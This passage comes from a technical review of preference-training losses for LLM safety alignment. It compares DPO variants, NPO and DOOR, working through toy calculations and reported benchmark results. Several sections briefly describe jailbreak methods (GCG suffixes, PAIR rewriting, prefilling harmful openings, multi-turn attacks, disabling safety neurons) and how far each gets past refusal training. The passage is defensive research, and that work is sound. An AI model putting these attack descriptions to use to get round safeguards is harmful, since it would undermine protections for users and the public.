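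In practice, developers estimate both the optimizer and the regularizer from the labelled responses. With one pair per prompt, the regularizer then depends only on the gap between the two responses. The optimizer also depends only on this gap, because the two responses' scores are equal and opposite. The loss therefore no longer fixes each response's own probability, and likelihood underdetermination returns.

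But the regularizer doesn't require labels, so it can also cover unlabelled responses. Guo and colleagues show that if it covers all responses, any optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every unlabelled response by the same constant C. It multiplies the reference probability of responses with a positive score by more than C, and of those with a negative score by less than C.

### The hyper response

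A sum over every possible response is impossible to compute, and sampling more responses would be slow. Guo and colleagues therefore treat all unobserved responses as one item, the hyper response H. Its probability requires no sampling:

π(H | x) = 1 − π(y⁺ | x) − π(y⁻ | x)

The loss for one pair then compares three items:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + T(r⁺ − r_H) + T(r⁻ − r_H)

where r⁺, r⁻ and r_H are the values of r for the preferred response, the rejected response and H. The first term is the DPO loss. The other two act as if annotators had compared each labelled response with H and split evenly.

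In the four-response example, H consists of B and the harmless answer, so it starts at 0.40. The table compares the two losses for several policies, with β = 0.5.

| Policy | Refusal | Harmful A | H | DPO loss | PRO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Pair keeps most of the probability | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.83 |
| Pair loses almost everything | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.958 | 0.22 | 2.32 |
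| Best policy under PRO | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.73 |

PRO gives the third policy a worse loss than the starting point, so the leak to unobserved responses no longer comes free.

At the best policy, C is 1.04. If B and the harmless answer keep their original ratio, B ends at 0.31, slightly above its starting probability of 0.30. PRO has stopped B from growing without limit but hasn't made it less likely. A also keeps a probability of 0.11, although it is labelled the worse response, because the regularizer becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. Guo and colleagues use this property to prove that an optimal policy exists, but it is a drawback for safety because the policy can never give a known harmful answer zero probability.

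If β is lowered to 0.1 in this example, the refusal gets more than 99% of the probability and B falls to about 0.2%. The harmless answer's probability falls by the same factor, because PRO receives no information that distinguishes that answer from B.

Grouping the responses also weakens the guarantee. The full regularizer fixes the ratio for each unobserved response, but the hyper response fixes only their total probability. The PRO loss would be the same if B took all of the 0.41 and the harmless answer had none. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little, because nearly all unobserved responses start out extremely unlikely and remain so after a moderate rise. That argument is reasonable for rare outputs, but it does not cover a harmful answer that the model already gives often.

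The limit on the total is also much weaker for real text than in the example. Two particular responses of a few hundred tokens have a combined probability close to zero, so H has a probability of almost exactly 1 before and after training. Fixing its total then adds almost nothing to the rule that probabilities sum to one. Guo and colleagues found that r_H and its gradient were practically zero, and set r_H to zero in all their reported experiments. The loss they actually used is

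loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + T(r⁺) + T(r⁻)

This version also depends only on the two responses in the pair, but T(r⁺) and T(r⁻) fix the level of each one by holding it near its reference probability. As with DPO, the effect on B depends on the parameters that B shares with the pair.

### How well does PRO work?

Guo and colleagues first trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF. As training went on under DPO, responses grew much longer and their quality dropped, while length and quality stayed steady under PRO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the preferred responses' rewards rose and then declined under DPO but stayed positive under PRO. With β tuned separately for each method, the Mistral model scored as follows:

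| Test | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| MT-Bench | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| IFEval | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| ARC | 61.8 | 61.3 |

PRO can also learn from labels on single responses, because it needs only a score for each response. Guo and colleagues tested this version under extreme imbalance by discarding 99% of the desirable responses in HH-RLHF, which left about 100 undesirable responses for each desirable one. A safety dataset could have a similar imbalance, because harmful answers are easy to generate in bulk.

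With the default settings, the model collapsed into repetitive, meaningless text. DeepSeek-V3, which judged helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, rated the model's answers above the dataset's preferred responses in only 5.6% of cases. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem. The researchers then increased α, here the weight on the regularizer. This raised the win rate to 35.2% at α = 10 and 57.2% at α = 17.5, but it fell to 52.0% at α = 25. The win rate with the full, balanced dataset had been 53.4%.

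This result occurs because α sets the maximum strength of the regularizer's pull on a response, while β controls only how quickly the pull reaches that maximum. When almost every label marks a response as undesirable, the maximum has to be high enough to stop the probabilities from collapsing. In the opposite case, with 99% of the undesirable responses removed, the win rate was 48.9% at the default setting and 50.6% at α = 10.

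The test shows that a model can learn from mostly negative examples if something keeps their probabilities up. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the judge gave a single verdict covering three qualities and Guo and colleagues did not report how often the model complied with dangerous requests.

### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, change the loss for safety data. They argue that one response in a pair is often much easier for a model to predict from the prompt than the other, and that the model overfits to the easier one. To measure this, they estimate mutual information, I, as the model's average uncertainty about each token without the prompt minus its average uncertainty with the prompt.

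Training Mistral-7B on the half of a safety dataset whose pairs had more equal values gave better results than training on the other half. The model answered safely 1.3 percentage points more often on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points more often on the unsafe part of XSTest.

Balanced DPO gives each side of the pair its own weight:

loss = −log σ( β · w⁺ · log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · w⁻ · log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

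w⁺ = 2 · I(y⁻)^1.5 / (I(y⁺)^1.5 + I(y⁻)^1.5), and w⁻ = 2 − w⁺

If the preferred response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, w⁺ is 0.52 and w⁻ is 1.48. Another factor keeps each update as strong overall as in ordinary DPO.

Zhao and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of them with unsafe prompts. For those prompts, they kept only pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses for two of the models. GCG and PAIR are automated jailbreaks. GCG adds a string of characters to the request, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite it.

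| Model and training | StrongReject | XSTest, unsafe | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, before training | 80.5 | 82.5 | 97.4 | 58 |
| Qwen2-7B, DPO | 84.0 | 81.5 | 93.5 | 76 |
| Qwen2-7B, SafeDPO | 86.5 | 80.5 | 90.9 | 68 |
| Qwen2-7B, Balanced DPO | 92.0 | 84.5 | 98.6 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B, before training | 47.1 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 70.3 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 72 |
| Mistral-7B, SafeDPO | 72.2 | 81.5 | 46.7 | 78 |
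| Mistral-7B, Balanced DPO | 73.5 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 80 |

Balanced DPO was the safest method on every test, including those on the third model, Vicuna-7B. Its scores on general tasks were close to those of ordinary DPO. The jailbreak tests were small, with 25 requests for GCG and 50 for PAIR, so the four-point gain over DPO on PAIR for Qwen2-7B amounts to two requests. Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so they did not measure over-refusal there. SafeDPO did much worse here than in the test by Kim and colleagues, where it gave harmless responses to all of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The models and judges were different, but the gap suggests that SafeDPO may be able to do better than these results show.

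It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from balancing the two sides. On Qwen2-7B, the weights alone raised the StrongReject score from 84.0% to 85.3% and the scaling factor alone raised it to 86.6%, but the two together raised it to 92.0%.

Balanced DPO does not fix the level of the two probabilities. When w⁻ is larger than w⁺, the loss improves if both responses become less likely by the same factor. On dangerous requests, w⁻ is probably often larger than w⁺, because Zhao and colleagues found that safe responses to them tended to have the higher mutual information. With separate logits and the weights above, B would rise more than 1.5 times as fast as under DPO in the first step.

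In the measured results, however, the models gave fewer harmful answers to new requests. The most likely reason is that a real model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so a stronger push against one harmful answer also lowers the probability of similar ones. Bounded DPO and Gate-DPO weaken that push in order to protect the preferred response. We have no comparable safety tests of either method, so we do not know whether they also lose some of this benefit.

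## Does it help to train refusals and penalise harmful answers separately?

Bounded DPO, Gate-DPO and Balanced DPO all adjust the comparison between two responses. Developers can instead drop the comparison, train the model to refuse, and penalise harmful answers with a separate loss term. Each response then needs only its own safety label, so if both answers to a dangerous request are harmful, training can penalise both.

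### Learning from yes-or-no labels

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed that yes-or-no labels can replace comparisons in general preference training. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method has one loss for acceptable responses and another for unacceptable ones:

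acceptable: loss = λ⁺ · [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

unacceptable: loss = λ⁻ · [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

Here r is the change in the response's log-probability since the start of training, z is the reference point, and λ⁺ and λ⁻ are fixed weights. In theory, z is the KL divergence from the reference model, which averages r over everything the policy might write, including unpaired harmful outputs. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z from responses matched with the wrong prompts, and training treats it as a constant. The reference point therefore affects the size of the gradient on the labelled responses but adds no gradient on any others.

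The push is strongest when r is close to z and fades in both directions, falling below 3% of its maximum by the time β(r − z) reaches 5 or −5. This makes sense for a harmful answer that has already become unlikely, but the push also fades for one that has become much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an example this hard to learn may have the wrong label. For safety it is a weakness, though probably a small one, since r starts at zero for every response.

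*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* compares KTO with DPO by splitting preference pairs into single examples, with preferred responses labelled acceptable and rejected ones unacceptable. A model based on Mistral-7B scored 53.5 on school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. It still scored 50.0 when KTO used only one response from each pair. Llama-7B trained with KTO still outperformed DPO when 90% of the acceptable responses were discarded.

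These tests measured general quality, not refusals. Splitting pairs this way would also label the less harmful of two harmful answers as acceptable, so a developer who wants to use KTO for safety needs labels that record whether each answer is safe. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually recommend giving acceptable responses at least as much total weight as unacceptable ones, but they suggest that giving unacceptable responses more weight may work better for preventing toxic outputs.

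### Why the NPO penalty fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO) needs no acceptable responses at all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it for unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if certain texts had never been in its training data. They took the DPO loss and removed the preferred response:

loss = −(2/β) · log σ( −β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

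The usual method at the time was gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards by minimising log π(y⁻ | x). This quantity has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce it further. NPO pushes in the same direction but multiplies the push by a weight

W = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), where ρ = π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)

NPO's weight starts at 1. With β at 0.5, it falls to 0.18 when the response is a hundred times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 when it is ten thousand times less likely. Gradient ascent keeps pushing against a response at full strength after the model has stopped giving it, which damages parameters the model needs for other text. NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

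Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic regression model, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. They also trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget biographies of fictional authors. Under gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly, then the model collapsed and wrote gibberish. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with further training on the remaining authors achieved meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's abilities.

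The fading weight is a problem for long answers because ρ covers the whole response. If every token in a 200-token harmful answer becomes about 10% less likely, the log-probability of the whole answer falls by about 20. With β at 0.5, the weight then drops to roughly 0.0001, so the penalty almost disappears even though no single token has changed much.

### Where does the probability go without a refusal?

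*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO, unlike DPO, does not require developers to specify what the model should answer instead, which is convenient for unlearning. Zhang and colleagues used NPO to make a model forget some authors and trained it further on the others. The model then answered questions about the forgotten authors with fluent but incorrect sentences of the same form. If NPO were used to remove a harmful answer to a dangerous request, the model could replace it with another harmful answer.

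The table shows this for the four-response example, with separate logits. Each method takes five training steps of size 1, with β = 0.5. The DPO loss has the same factor of 2/β as NPO, so that its first step matches the one in the original example.

| Training | Refusal | Harmful A | Harmful B | Harmless other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
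| NPO against A | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Supervised training on the refusal | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Supervised training plus NPO | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

NPO alone nearly eliminates A, but the trained policy then gives B 85% of the time. This is the squeezing effect. B gains the most because it was initially three times as likely as the refusal. The combined probability of the two harmful answers rises from 80% to 87%.

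Supervised training on the refusal lowers the probability of both A and B without using either as a training example. Adding NPO then removes most of A's remaining probability but barely changes B's. In a real network, lowering A's probability may also lower B's through shared parameters, so NPO can do better than it does here. But the example shows why a penalty on known harmful answers needs to be paired with training on a safe response.

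### How DOOR combines the two

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combined supervised refusal training with NPO. They call the method dual-objective optimization for refusal, or DOOR. Its loss is

loss = −log π(y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − (2/β) · log σ( −β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

where y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ is a harmful answer. The first term trains the model to refuse even when the text so far already contains the opening of the harmful answer. The second term is NPO. The researchers also trained the model on ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities, and gave this part 80% of the total weight.

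If we leave out the harmful opening and treat each response as having its own logit, a small DOOR step changes the logits in proportion to three amounts:

- +1 for the refusal
- −W for the harmful answer
- −(1 − W) · π(y | x) for every response y, including the two above

DPO pushes less on both the refusal and the harmful answer as the margin between them grows. Under DOOR, the +1 for the refusal is constant. The third amount offsets it as the refusal's probability approaches 1, but a wide margin alone does not weaken the push.

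The separate penalty has a similar advantage. Suppose the refusal's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.50 while A's falls from 0.90 to 0.45. With β at 0.5, DPO's push against A drops to about 6% of its starting strength, mostly because the refusal has gained so much, even though A is still almost as likely as the refusal. NPO's weight depends only on A, so it is still at 83% of its starting value.

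The third amount is the only one that affects unpaired responses such as B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could help the model resist unfamiliar attacks. However, it makes harmless responses less likely as well as harmful ones. It also comes from the supervised term, so DPO with an added supervised term has it too. Their published gradient omits the factor of 2 in the NPO loss, which makes this amount look large from the start. With the factor included, W starts at 1 and the amount starts at zero. DOOR's first step is then identical to DPO's, and the downward push on B grows only as A becomes less likely.

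### Refusing partway through a harmful answer

Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. If something gets the model past those tokens, it often continues with the harmful answer. Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening addresses this weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) had already proposed training on such examples, calling them "safety recovery examples", and tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training changed the model's predictions much further into harmful responses.

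To build an example, Zhao and colleagues take a dangerous request, add a random number of tokens from the start of a known harmful answer, and use a refusal as the target. For the neighbour's door, the model might receive the first words of the lock-picking explanation and learn to stop and decline.

Such an example lowers the probability of many harmful answers besides the one it came from. The next-token probabilities after the opening must sum to one, so making a refusal more likely there reduces the total probability of all other continuations. If the chance of continuing with harmful text at that point falls from 90% to 9%, the combined probability of all harmful answers that begin with that opening falls tenfold. Most of these answers appear nowhere in the training data. The example doesn't directly reduce the probability of harmful answers with a different opening, so any reduction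 there depends on the model generalising.

Some evidence suggests that models have the information they need to do this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply, inserted them partway through an answer, and examined the model's hidden states there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answers went on, but the signal was much weaker at the answers' ordinary tokens. A model may therefore detect that it is writing something harmful without acting on it, and recovery examples could teach it to act.

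### Giving some refusal tokens more weight

Not every token in a refusal matters equally. Words such as "cannot" change the direction of a response, while much of what follows is filler. Weighted DOOR, or W-DOOR, therefore multiplies the supervised loss on each token by

weight = (π* / π_ref)^(1/τ)

where π* is the probability that a safer model gives the token, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and τ is 5 in the main experiments. If the safer model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.60 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the ratio is 30 and the weight is about 2. Zhao and colleagues suggest a DPO-trained model as the safer one, so W-DOOR can use DPO's results to decide which tokens to emphasise, even though it replaces DPO's loss.

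W-DOOR also applies the NPO penalty to each harmful token separately. This avoids the problem with long answers, because a fall in one token's probability no longer weakens the penalty on all the others. W-DOOR suppressed the later tokens of harmful answers better than the other methods. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lower weight on refusal tokens that also occur in harmful answers, but the separate penalties could be another reason.

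### How well does DOOR resist attacks?

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on refusals and harmful answers for requests from two safety datasets. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The first four columns give attack success rates, where lower is better. Prefilling starts the response with a harmful opening, while GCG and AutoDAN are automated jailbreaks. HellaSwag tests common sense and shows whether the model has kept its general abilities.

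| Training | Prefilling | Multi-turn | GCG | AutoDAN | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.547 | 0.521 | 0.307 | 0.198 | 0.577 | 0.409 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.521 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.564 | 0.456 |
| Supervised refusals | 0.071 | 0.511 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.564 | 0.396 |
| DOOR | 0.055 | 0.489 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.565 | 0.407 |
| W-DOOR | 0.034 | 0.447 | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.573 | 0.440 |
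| Representation rerouting | 0.338 | 0.213 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.574 | 0.404 |

The data used for all the trained models in the middle four rows, including the DPO model, contained refusals that followed harmful openings. Supervised training on these refusals lowered prefilling success by 0.476, or 97% of DOOR's total improvement. Adding NPO lowered it by only another 0.016. NPO contributed more against the automated jailbreaks, accounting for about a quarter of DOOR's improvement on GCG and two-fifths on AutoDAN. These results therefore support better refusal data more strongly than a separate penalty on harmful answers.

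DPO also generalised to some extent. It cut GCG success by more than half, although the training data contained no such attacks and the test requests came from a different dataset. It did about as well as supervised training on both automated jailbreaks, but was three times as vulnerable to prefilling despite being trained on the same kind of data.

The token probabilities help explain this gap. After a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did, which is another case of likelihood displacement. Even so, prefilling attacks succeeded less than half as often, so penalising harmful answers must have helped. DPO and NPO mostly changed the first few tokens of a response, while the supervised methods also changed later ones.

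None of these methods did much against multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over a conversation. DOOR lowered their success rate only from 0.521 to 0.489, and DPO didn't lower it at all. Zhao and colleagues think the main reason is that the training data contained no long conversations. Representation rerouting, which trains the model's internal states, lowered the rate to 0.213 but was far weaker than DOOR against prefilling attacks.

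The methods ranked differently on the smaller Gemma model under multi-turn attacks. DPO reduced the rate from 0.554 to 0.446, DOOR to 0.525 and W-DOOR to 0.347. But DPO also did the most damage to Gemma's general abilities. It lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 0.536 to 0.478, while DOOR and W-DOOR kept it above 0.50.

The XSTest figures are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues present them as refusals of harmless requests, but the original Llama model's rate of 41% is surprisingly high. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a model that refused every unsafe prompt and no safe ones would refuse 44% of the total. The figures may therefore cover the whole benchmark, in which case they are a poor measure of over-refusal.

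### An outside test of W-DOOR

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested W-DOOR on Gemma-2-2B-IT with the original training settings. Across ten kinds of reworded harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 41.6% to 35.4%, a much smaller gain in safety than in the original experiments. Over-refusal clearly increased, with refusals of 100 harmless XSTest prompts rising from 2% to 9%. W-DOOR's training focused on recovering from harmful openings, which may help little when a request is merely phrased in an unusual way.

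Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared W-DOOR with their own method, which reached 13.2% on the same attacks with 4% over-refusal. Their method uses the ordinary DPO loss, so it penalises harmful answers in the same way as standard training. But during training it gradually switches off the neurons most closely linked to refusals, and it restores them afterwards. This forces the model to learn to refuse using other parts of the network.

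Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also ran DPO on the same data without switching off any neurons. They tested the models against an attack that disables safety-related neurons and scored the attack's success from 0 to 1. The score was 0.71 for the original model, 0.62 after W-DOOR, 0.52 after DPO alone and 0.23 after their full method. The same pairwise loss gave very different results depending on which neurons could contribute during training. They did not report how DPO alone performed on the reworded requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on those requests came from the extra training data.

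### When DPO beats supervised training

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) got much better results from DPO than Zhao and colleagues did. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, they tested four models on 20 kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average attack success rate after supervised safety training, after adding DPO, and after using their own method.

| Model | Supervised safety training | With DPO | Alignment-weighted DPO |
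|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

Adding DPO lowered the attack success rate by about two-thirds or more in every model. The pairs could include only a tiny fraction of possible harmful answers, so the models must have generalised to many outside the pairs. General abilities declined slightly in the two Llama-3 models, by 1.4 and 2.5 percentage points.

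Alignment-weighted DPO is for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model can reason correctly and still give a harmful answer, or reason badly and give a safe one. These two kinds of mismatch made up about 15% of the failures that Hu and colleagues examined. Their method computes one DPO loss for the reasoning and another for the answer, and gives more weight to the part where the two responses differ more in harmfulness. Both losses are still pairwise, so the method changes which part of a harmful response training penalises more, but adds no penalty for responses outside the pair. The last column also reflects a different supervised stage, in which the models learned to reason about safety. That stage alone brought the rate below 8% in all four models.

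The results from DOOR and Hu and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. DOOR's clearest advantage was on prefilled harmful openings, where its supervised term trains the behaviour that the test measures. Hu and colleagues tested reworded and disguised requests, and they built their DPO pairs from adversarial prompts and responses that differed clearly in harmfulness. Neither team trained both DOOR and DPO on those pairs, so the experiments do not establish which loss would do better on them.

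## Can training penalise many harmful answers at once?

DOOR penalises each harmful answer separately, but each penalty still applies to only one answer in the dataset. Researchers have tried to widen the penalty by training on several rejected responses to each prompt, or by penalising any answer that is close to a known harmful one in meaning or in the model's internal states. With the second method, penalising one explanation of lock-picking might also penalise its paraphrases.

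### Comparing sets of responses

Developers often sample several responses to each prompt, score them all, and then train DPO on only the best and the worst. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, extended the DPO loss to use the others as well. Their method, MPO, divides the responses into a preferred set and a rejected set. The loss is

loss = −log [ Σ⁺ exp r(y) / (Σ⁺ exp r(y) + Σ⁻ exp r(y)) ]

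where r(y) is β times the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, Σ⁺ is a sum over the preferred responses and Σ⁻ is a sum over the rejected ones. If each set contains one response, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp r(y⁺) turns it into 1 / (1 + exp(−βm)). That is σ(βm), so the loss becomes the DPO loss.

Suppose the refusal is preferred in the four-response example and the harmful answers A and B are both rejected. If each response has its own logit, the logits of A and B each fall half as much as the refusal's rises. The last column shows DPO with only A rejected, when the refusal's logit has also risen by 3.

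| Response | Start | MPO, refusal +1 | MPO, refusal +3 | DPO, refusal +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Harmful A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Harmful B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Harmless other | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

B now becomes less likely from the first step. But a harmful answer missing from the rejected set would at first become more likely, in the same proportion as the harmless answer.

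Adding rejected responses also weakens the push on each one. At the start of training, DPO pushes down its single rejected response with a strength of 0.5β, while MPO, with nine rejected responses and one preferred, pushes down each of the nine with a strength of only 0.1β. As training continues, the push shifts towards the rejected responses that have lost the least probability relative to the reference model. MPO's loss, like DPO's, stays the same if all the listed responses become less likely by the same factor.

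Gupta and colleagues prove that a kind of bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. However, the theorem concerns the average of an attribute, such as length, over acceptable responses. It doesn't limit the probability of harmful responses outside the set.

On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, a Mistral-7B model scored 18.4 after MPO and 16.6 after DPO. A weighted version, which gives more influence to responses with unusually high or low scores, reached 20.3. Another version, with one preferred response and several rejected ones, is the closest to a safety dataset with one refusal and many harmful answers. It scored 15.2 on Mistral-7B, below DPO, and 17.3 on Llama-3-8B, slightly above DPO's 16.9.

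Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, had more success with one preferred response. Their best loss was

loss = −log σ(N · p⁺ − Σ p⁻)

where N is the number of rejected responses and p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Because the loss uses p and not its logarithm, it pushes hardest on the rejected responses that the model is still likely to write (if their lengths are similar). This is a useful property for safety. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, the method's win rate was 21.6%, compared with 15.9% for DPO and 23.4% for SimPO.

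How developers fill the two sets also matters. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and put the two with the highest reward in the preferred set. For a dangerous request, both of those responses could be harmful, so a version for safety training would need a refusal in the preferred set and safety labels for the other responses.

### Choosing different kinds of bad answer

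If a developer samples 32 answers to a question, many will be near-duplicates. Training on all of them is expensive, and the lowest-scoring few may all make the same mistake. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, therefore choose a small set of varied negatives. They score each answer with a reward model and compute its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers lie close together. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response. They compare three rules for choosing k negatives from the others:

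- BottomK takes the k lowest-scoring answers.
- Coreset sorts the answers into k clusters by embedding and takes the lowest-scoring answer from each.
- Opt-Select looks for the set S of k answers with the lowest cost, where

cost(S) = Σ exp(R̄ − R_i) · d(i, S)

R_i is answer i's reward, between 0 and 1, R̄ is the average reward, and d(i, S) is the distance from answer i to the nearest member of S, the set of chosen negatives. The objective is high when a low-scoring answer lies far from every chosen negative. An exact search for the minimum is slow for large samples, so the algorithm can start from a random set and keep swapping one answer for another as long as each swap lowers the objective. The final set's objective value is at most five times the minimum.

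Take the neighbour's door again, with k = 2. Two explanations of lock-picking score 0.1 each and lie 1 apart. An explanation of forcing a window scores 0.3 and lies 10 from both, and a refusal scores 0.9. BottomK picks both lock-picking answers and leaves the window uncovered, at a cost of 10.5. One lock-picking answer and the window answer together cost only 1.3. (Both figures leave out the refusal, which adds the same amount to each if it is equally far from all three harmful answers.)

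The general algorithm also takes each answer's probability as an input, but none of the three rules uses it directly. Probability matters only because the model samples its likely answers more often.

The guarantee for Opt-Select assumes that removing one answer also limits nearby answers. If a chosen negative has probability zero, an answer at distance d from it can have probability at most L · d, for some constant L. Under this assumption, Gupta and colleagues prove that the lowest-cost set allows the highest expected reward. But the assumptions exempt the best answer from this limit. A policy that always gives the best answer therefore satisfies them for any choice of negatives, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer one choice over another.

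The assumption is also hard to apply to real text. Any particular long answer already has a probability close to zero, so the limit has no effect unless L is extremely small. Whether penalising an answer also lowers the probability of its neighbours depends on the network's shared parameters, and the theorem assumes that it does.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second row uses the SimPO loss on the best and worst of the 32 answers.

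| Negatives | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.4 | 26.9 |
| Worst answer only | 47.6 | 34.6 |
| BottomK | 50.8 | 35.3 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 39.4 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 |

Penalising several bad answers instead of one raised Arena-Hard scores by less than a point, and choosing varied bad answers added another three to four points. Simple clustering did better than Opt-Select, despite Opt-Select's theoretical backing.

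Varied negatives could be valuable for safety, because a model may know many distinct ways to do something dangerous. But both Coreset and Opt-Select can penalise good answers. Coreset takes a negative from every cluster, even one that contains only good answers. Opt-Select's weights differ by a factor of at most 2.7 between the best and worst possible rewards, so it can still choose a negative from a large group of good answers. Choosing negatives only from answers labelled harmful would avoid this.

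The sampling also takes a lot of compute. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000, so sampling 32 answers for each means generating and scoring about two million answers.

### Borrowing negatives from other prompts

Hong and colleagues found a cheaper source of negatives in the mismatched responses whose rewards DPO had left too high. Their own method, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), uses these responses in training:

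loss = −log [ exp r(y⁺) / (exp r(y⁺) + Σ exp r(strong) + Σ exp r(weak)) ]

The strong negatives are the rejected responses to the prompt itself. The weak ones are responses to other prompts in the same training batch, so they require no extra sampling or labels. With one strong negative and no weak ones, the loss is the same as the DPO loss.

EPA comes from a model of preferences in which each response competes with every other possible response. Unlike the Bradley-Terry fit, this model always has a unique best fit. Computing that fit would require summing over all responses, so EPA estimates the sum from a sample. Hong and colleagues prove that the estimate's error approaches zero as the number of samples grows, if the negatives come from a suitable distribution. In practice, they chose a mixture of strong and weak negatives by intuition and experiment, so the proof serves more as motivation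 for EPA than as a guarantee.

They tested different mixtures on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which started at 8.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.44 on MT-Bench.

| Strong negatives | Weak negatives | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.4 | 7.55 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.4 | 6.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.1 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.2 | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.6 | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 17.3 | 7.50 |
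| 3 | 2 | 22.0 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.5 | 7.19 |

Weak negatives achieved little alone but helped when combined with strong ones. Adding more weak negatives did not always improve results, and training with six of them and one strong negative gave a lower AlpacaEval 2 score than DPO. Weak negatives also take extra computation and memory, because the model has to compute the probability of every borrowed response for the new prompt.

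For a dangerous request, most borrowed responses would be poor negatives because they are unrelated to it. Lowering the probability of a soup recipe as a reply to a question about locks does little to stop the model from explaining how to force a window. EPA could even train the model against refusing, because the preferred response to another prompt in a safety dataset may be a general refusal such as "I can't help with that", which is also a good reply to the dangerous request. A developer could avoid this by borrowing only harmful responses.

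The experiments with MPO, MPPO, AMPO and EPA all measured general answer quality. None measured harmful answers, so we don't know how much safety would improve with larger sets of negatives, or whether they would protect against harmful answers outside those sets.

### Penalising words with similar meanings

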